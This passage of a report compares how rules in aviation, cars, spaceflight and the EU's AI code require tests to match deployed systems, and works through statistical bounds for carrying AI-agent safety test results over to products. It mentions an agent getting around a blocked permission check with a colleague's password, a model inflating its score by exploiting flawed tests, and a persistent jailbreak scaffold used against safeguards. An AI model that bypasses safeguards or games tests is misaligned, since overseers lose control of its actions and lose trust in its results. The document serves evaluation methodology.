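The closest equivalent for AI models is the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Developers commit to evaluating these models under conditions that match how they expect people to use them, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools. They have to consider products they plan to build with the model, and known uses of similar models unless they can rule out that people will use theirs in the same way. They also commit to getting as much out of the model as a relevant attacker could. That requirement suits claims about capability more than claims about ordinary use.

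The code lacks the car regulation's detailed procedure for proving that a match is good enough. "Equivalent" could mean a scaffold with the same general design. That would be too weak a requirement, because Gringras's two map-reduce scaffolds affected the same model's score very differently. A developer could apply the car regulation's approach by deciding how large a difference in harmful actions it would accept, then running a sample of the same tasks in both the test scaffold and the product.

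American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time as New York's adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Neither article mentions a rule on how closely a test's scaffold, tools or safeguards must match the product. A developer could promise such a match in its published framework or leave the subject out.

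### Who has to show that a difference is harmless

| Rules | Who justifies the difference | Main evidence | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Software developer | Tests on the target computer, and analysis of other differences | Aviation authority |
| ISO 26262 | Carmaker or supplier | Analysis of differences, and further tests on the target | Safety assessor, who may belong to the same company |
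| Goddard's rules | Spacecraft project | Assessment of each exception's risk | Engineers from other divisions |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Vehicle manufacturer | Comparison of simulated and real results, and analysis of uncertainty | Approval authority, which may run physical tests |
| Draft UN regulation | Vehicle manufacturer | Safety case with combined test results | Approval authority |
| EU Code of Practice | AI developer | Its own account of its evaluations | The EU's AI Office |

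All of these rules place the burden on the organisation that builds or runs the system. This is reasonable, because an outsider who sees only a test report would struggle to list the differences between the test environment and the deployed system. Reviewers still need a way to request more evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering association SAE proposed guidance for the UN rules in April 2026 that would let assessors request additional test evidence and use confirmatory tests to check whether the manufacturer's own testing was accurate.

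A written justification can cover only the differences that its author knows about. Boeing's engineers did not know that their emulator had the wrong thruster map, so they could not have listed it as an exception. DO-178C and ISO 26262 guard against this by requiring some tests on the target even if the analysis finds nothing suspicious. The EU's code for AI does not require tests of the finished product as firmly, although a language model's serving software can introduce the kind of hidden fault that such tests would find.

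### Cost and changes after the test

Tests with real hardware can be extremely expensive. Gill and colleagues report that NASA fired the space shuttle's main engines 2,307 times on the ground, for a total of 228 hours. Before the first flight, engineers also fired three engines together, attached to a realistic tank and rear fuselage. Only 18 of these combined tests were run, but they revealed at least four significant failures, and engineers changed designs and inspections in response. The tests were worth their cost, but few projects could afford so many.

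An AI developer can copy its product for a test much more cheaply than NASA can build an engine, but the number of configurations makes testing difficult. Customers may put the same model into thousands of scaffolds, most of which the developer never sees. The developer can afford to test its own products and a few common outside scaffolds, but someone who builds an unusual agent has to repeat the tests on it or accept that the published results may not apply.

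AI products also change after testing, often without a new model name, much as spacecraft change when they are repaired. Before the shuttle flight STS-93, technicians used pins to plug two damaged oxygen tubes in one of *Columbia*'s engines. They treated this as a standard repair that did not require another test firing. A pin came loose in flight and damaged the engine's nozzle. In earlier ground tests, 19 such pins had come loose, all but one during the first firing after the repair, so a single test firing would probably have exposed the weak pin.

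Gill and colleagues recommend independently assessing every software change made after the last complete test, and repeating the affected tests if the risk is too high. The European Commission links a vehicle's approval to an identification number for the relevant software. Manufacturers must report every year whether the cars on the road are performing as they did in the assessment before sale, and report serious accidents without delay.

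The EU's code for AI requires developers to update their reports when a change, such as new tools or further training, seriously undermines the earlier safety argument. They generally also have to update the reports for their most capable models every six months. Six months is a long time for a product like Claude Code, where three changes lowered quality within two months. Repeating the full evaluation after every prompt change would be impractical. A reasonable compromise would be to run a fixed set of short safety tests automatically on the finished product, and to repeat the full evaluation after changes to the model, its tools or its safeguards.

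### Access for outside evaluators

Independent evaluators need access to the deployed configuration to test it. A developer's public interface may use a different system prompt, different classifiers or different serving software from its coding tool, and outsiders usually cannot see which of these differ. To test the model without its safeguards, evaluators also need a version that is not available to the public.

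Two companies widened this access in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of the nonprofit evaluator METR had received access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

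Evaluators with this kind of access could compare a test setup with the real product component by component, if their agreed scope includes it. But they need the company's consent. An EU vehicle approval authority can refuse approval if the manufacturer does not supply the evidence, while an AI evaluator denied access to the deployed configuration can only report the denial.

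## When a test result carries over to another system

Developers who have to justify a difference between the tested and deployed systems need to know what makes a justification sound. Computer scientists have partly answered this for *model checking*, in which a program explores every state a system can reach and checks whether the system meets its specification. Many systems have too many states for this, so engineers check a simpler system and then ask whether the result holds for the original.

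### Test systems that can do more or less than the original

*Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) builds a simpler version of a system by merging states. Whenever the original can move from one state to another, the simpler system must be able to move between the corresponding merged states, so it can imitate everything the original does. It may also do things the original cannot. Such a system is called an *over-approximation*. Clarke and colleagues proved that a property that holds on every path through the simpler system also holds on every path through the original.

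A traffic light cycles through green, yellow and red. An engineer simplifies it by merging green and yellow into one state called "go". The simpler light can move from "go" to "go", because the real light moves from green to yellow, and from "go" to red. From red it can only move to "go". Red never directly follows red in the simpler light, so the same is true of the real one. But the simpler light can stay on "go" forever, which the real light cannot, so an engineer who uses the simpler light to check whether the real one always turns red again gets a false alarm.

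An *under-approximation* can do only part of what the original can, like the mock file server that never timed out.

| What the test system can do | If it never fails | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the deployed system can, and perhaps more | The deployed system never fails either | The failure may be a false alarm |
| Only part of what the deployed system can | Little follows | The failure is real |
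| Some things the deployed system cannot, but not everything it can | Little follows | The failure may be a false alarm |

Most test setups belong in the bottom row. The small car's simulator produced images that made one driver leave its lane unnecessarily, and it did not reproduce the poor depth readings that made the other driver hit obstacles.

A simplification also has to keep whatever the claim is about. Clarke and colleagues checked a program that multiplies two 16-bit numbers. The program was too large to check directly, so they kept only the remainders after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32, which together identify any 16-bit result. But the specification allowed the program to report an overflow instead of a result, so a program that always reported an overflow would have passed. They needed another check to rule this out, which kept only the approximate size of the numbers. Safety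 tests have the same weakness when an agent can pass by refusing every task.

Clarke and colleagues also give conditions under which the simpler system and the original always get the same answers. In their experience, these conditions generally allow very little simplification. A tester who needs the answers to match exactly will therefore have to test something close to the real system, while one who needs results to carry over in only one direction can leave out much more.

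### When a harsher test gives an upper bound

An agent tested with its safeguards off seems to be an over-approximation of the deployed agent, because it can do everything the deployed agent can and more. If so, its rate of harm in the test is an upper bound on the deployed agent's rate.

Suppose every task is run twice with the same random choices, once with a safeguard and once without. The two runs are identical until the safeguard blocks something. If the block ends the session, any harm in the protected run must have happened before it, so the unprotected run contains that harm too. The harm rate without the safeguard is then an upper bound on the rate with it for that mix of tasks, provided that stopping halfway does no harm itself. But an agent stopped while moving a database may leave it unusable, and a car that brakes for a false alarm may be hit from behind.

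The bound can also fail if the agent carries on after a block, as Mythos 5 often did. Suppose an agent without a permission check does harm in 4 of 10,000 tasks. Adding the check prevents three of these cases but also blocks harmless commands in 200 other tasks. In six of those, the agent gets around the block by using a colleague's password. The product with the check therefore does harm in seven tasks, compared with four in the supposedly harsher test.

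If the agent had done harm in 40 tasks without the check, and the check had prevented 30 of them, the product would have done harm in 16 tasks and the bound would have held. So the bound is least reliable for agents that rarely do harm, which are the ones developers most want to release. Testers can correct the bound by measuring how often agents do harm after a wrongly blocked command and adding that rate to the total.

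### Failures the test misses

Model checkers examine every path, but testers see only a sample, so they need a version of this logic for failure rates. Suppose every task runs on both the test setup and the deployed system. Whenever the deployed system fails, the test either fails too or misses the failure. The failures that both share cannot outnumber all the test's failures, so

deployed failure rate ≤ test failure rate + rate of missed failures.

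False alarms make this bound looser but never wrong. For a true over-approximation, the rate of missed failures is zero.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives an exact upper bound on a failure rate for any number of failures in independent runs. With no failures in *n* runs, the bound is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so 300,000 simulated runs without a failure put the simulated failure rate below about 1 in 100,000. If testers then repeat 300 randomly chosen runs on the real system and find no failures that the simulator missed, the bound on the rate of missed failures is only about 1%. Adding the two bounds limits the deployed failure rate to about 1%, a thousand times the simulated figure. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so their sum holds with at least 90% confidence.

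Ten times as many simulated runs would lower the total bound only from 0.9946% to 0.9937%. The simulation adds nothing to this bound, because the 300 real runs alone would have given about 1%. The simulator showed no failures in 300,000 runs, so it very probably showed none in the 300 paired runs. Finding no missed failures in those pairs therefore just means that the real system did not fail. Showing by testing alone that the simulator misses failures in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs would take about 300,000 real runs, which would make the simulator unnecessary. To claim a low rate without that many real runs, testers need an argument for why the simulator does not miss failures.

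Vincent and colleagues let users add such an argument as a number, α. If the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most α, the bound on the real rate is the simulated bound plus α. Users have to find α themselves, which the researchers concede may be difficult.

Because α compares only the two rates, missed failures and false alarms can cancel out. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a learned simulator that predicts video of the results of a robot's actions. Across 24 combinations of task, control program and difficulty, its success rates were too high by 0.42 percentage points on average, but the average error was 7.08 points when direction was ignored. An α based on the 0.42-point average would be too small for many individual combinations. A baseline simulator was worse, with an average error of 12.92 points, largely because it showed failed grasps as successes. These comparisons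 used another simulator as the reference, so the errors relative to a real robot could be larger.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, attribute the gap between a simulated estimate and a real one to chance in the simulated sample, chance in the real sample, and the simulator's bias. More runs reduce the effects of chance, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

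In their invented example, a car has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, mainly because the simulated rate also rises to 2.55% in the example. At the original rate, doubling the runs would have given only about 84%. The simulator passes after its developers improve it and the simulated rate reaches 2.9%.

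When failures are rare, passing such a check is weak evidence that a simulator is accurate. A small sample of real results will usually contain no failures, so a simulator that fails to reproduce them will still match it. Zhao and colleagues therefore want testers to add evidence about the simulator's physical models and how well it was developed.

*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures the mismatch directly by comparing simulated and real behaviour in randomly sampled situations and recording the largest gap. With 300 samples, testers can be about 95% confident (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) that at most 1% of situations have a larger gap. The method doesn't limit how large the gap could be in those situations.

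*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) goes further, with a bound that varies with the system's state and the command it receives, and that covers states between the samples. Such a bound has to assume that behaviour does not change too sharply from one state to the next, which is reasonable for many motors and tyres but much less so for software. For example, Ariane 5's inertial unit could convert 32,767 but shut down when given a slightly larger number.

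### Where simulated runs can replace real ones

Simulation is more helpful for estimating an average, such as the distance a car keeps from other vehicles. With unlimited simulated runs, the method of Luo and colleagues multiplies the estimate's variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between paired real and simulated results. If ρ = 0.8, the factor is 0.36, so 300 real runs combined with simulation give as precise an estimate as about 833 real runs alone (300 / 0.36).

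| Correlation ρ | Variance left with unlimited simulation | What 300 real runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 330 runs |
| 0.5 | 75% | 400 runs |
| 0.8 | 36% | 833 runs |
| 0.95 | 10% | 3,077 runs |

Most of the gain comes early. At ρ = 0.8, 3,000 further simulated runs already make the 300 real ones worth 717.

The test that takes fewer resources does not have to be a realistic simulation. Luo and colleagues also used open-loop scores on nuPlan to estimate a closed-loop average for scenes near long vehicles. The two scores had a 0.79 correlation, and 350 paired runs plus 1,669 open-loop runs estimated the average as precisely as 715 closed-loop runs. Open-loop scores can thus cut the number of closed-loop runs needed by about half, even when they would be misleading if used on their own to judge a planner.

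Robot researchers use a related method called *prediction-powered inference*. They average many simulated runs, then correct that average by the mean difference between real and simulated results in a small paired sample. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They tested one control program on 60 real objects, then simulated those objects and as many as 700 others. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%.

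The 1 − ρ² formula would have predicted a saving of about 52%. Part of the difference probably arises because Badithela and colleagues used cautious confidence intervals that are guaranteed to be valid even for small samples. They warn that the intervals in Luo's method lack this guarantee. In a trial where one simulator stood in for the real world, those intervals could contain the true average less often than their stated confidence level, and adding simulated runs could make this worse.

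The correlation also depends on the mix of tasks. Another control program started from four positions, one harder than the rest. Across all four, real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.59, and the method saved more than 20% of the real trials. When the researchers left out the hard position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulation saved no trials. The simulation reproduced the difference between the hard position and the easy ones, but it couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble at the easy ones. A value of ρ measured on a broad mix of tasks may not hold for a narrower one.

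*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also uses prediction-powered inference for robots, with simulated scenes reconstructed by Gaussian splatting. *DreamFAR* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between a learned simulator and a real robot, but these methods can't use that figure as ρ, because it compares six averages of 32 episodes each and ρ concerns individual paired runs. The 0.71 indicates whether the simulator ranks tasks and control programs roughly correctly. The simulator tended to overestimate how much of a task the robot would complete.

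None of these methods solves the problem of rare failures, since even 833 runs are far too few to establish a rate of 1 in 100,000.

### Naming the mechanisms that differ

Anyone arguing about the mismatch has to identify which parts of the test differ from reality. From 2011 on, the computer scientists Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed a theory of *transportability*, which covers when the results of an experiment in one setting can be used in another. Researchers first draw a diagram of which variables influence which others. They then mark every variable whose value may come about differently in the two settings. The theory determines whether they can calculate the result for the new setting from the old experiment and whatever they can observe in the new setting.

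In the simplest case, only the frequency of some condition differs. The tester can then measure the failure rate under each condition and weight it by how often that condition occurs in real use:

deployed failure rate = sum over all conditions of (failure rate under the condition × its frequency in real use).

For example, suppose a tester makes the mock file server time out in half of all tasks. The agent deletes the wrong folder after half of these timeouts and never otherwise, so it fails in 25% of test tasks. On the real server, only one task in 200 times out. Weighting the two failure rates by how often timeouts do and don't occur there gives a deployed rate of 0.5 × 0.005 + 0 × 0.995 = 0.0025, or one failure in 400 tasks, which is a hundredth of the raw test rate. The tester could not have made this correction with the original mock, because it never timed out and so gave her no failure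 rate for tasks with timeouts.

Zhao and colleagues use the same sum for driving, with types of scenario as the conditions. They note that the frequencies of these scenarios are hard to estimate and change over time, for example because of new roads and roadworks.

Reweighting works only if the agent responds to a timeout the same way in both settings. If the product runs the model on different serving software, the failure rate under each condition may change, and the tester has to measure it again on the product. Leaving a variable unmarked also means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both settings. When Epoch AI tested GPT-OSS through Amazon Bedrock, few people would have thought to mark the path by which the reasoning setting reached the model.

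### How the claim determines the match

OpenAI divides the claims that outside evaluators test into capability, safeguard performance and comparison, and recommends a different setup for each.

One real path to success is enough to show that a model has a capability. The test can therefore omit much of the deployed system, but it must not add an easier path. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 first suggested that the model could handle tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Clarke and colleagues warn of the same problem in model checking, where the simpler system may contain a path that the original does not.

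Leaving parts of the deployed system out of a test matters more when the test is used to claim that a model lacks a capability. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's practice networks when the scaffold used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long run when the context fills up. A test without compaction would have understated the danger.

To support a claim about safeguards, a test must use the actual safeguards and an attacker at least as strong as the one they are meant to stop. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a scaffold that inserted a jailbreak and kept it in place from turn to turn. The jailbreak worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. If the testers had tried only simple prompts, their result would have supported only a claim about simple prompts. OpenAI also warns that giving the attacker too large a budget can exaggerate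 the risk, producing the kind of false alarm that comes from over-approximation.

To compare models, OpenAI recommends using the same tasks, scoring and budget for each one. An error that affects all the models equally doesn't distort the comparison. This is why METR retested models when it changed its evaluation software and tasks, instead of comparing new scores with old ones. But the shared setup has to preserve the models' ranking, and in HarnessRisk the safest model differed between scaffolds.

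OpenAI's three categories do not cover how often a product causes harm in ordinary use, which is the claim that requires the closest match.

### Deciding whether to replace a component

Testers often cannot tell whether a stand-in can do too much or too little. *Automatic Abstraction* describes a form of model checking that can return "unknown" as well as true or false. Engineers who get "unknown" then need a more complete model. Sorokin and colleagues follow a similar rule when choosing between their fast and detailed driving simulators. When in doubt, they use the detailed one, because they consider a missed failure worse than a false alarm. Testers can treat a single component in the same way:

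1. State the claim, the conditions it covers and, if it concerns a rate, the highest acceptable one.
2. List everything the real component does that could affect the result, including delays, errors and leftover functions. Use recordings of the component at work as well as its specification.
3. If the claim is that something can happen, remove anything from the stand-in that makes it easier than it would be in reality. Confirm any success with the real component.
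4. If the claim is that something never or rarely happens, add whatever the stand-in lacks. Make each condition at least as common as in real use, or record its frequency and reweight the results.
5. Run a random sample of tasks with both the stand-in and the real component, and count missed failures separately from false alarms. Also run tasks chosen to strain the component, but leave them out of the rate.
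6. For a claim about a rate, add the upper bound on missed failures to the upper bound on the test's failure rate. If the total is acceptable, use the stand-in.
7. If the total is too high, look for an argument that closes the gap, for example that the stand-in runs the component's own code, or that separate tests cover everything it leaves out. Without a convincing argument, put the real component back.
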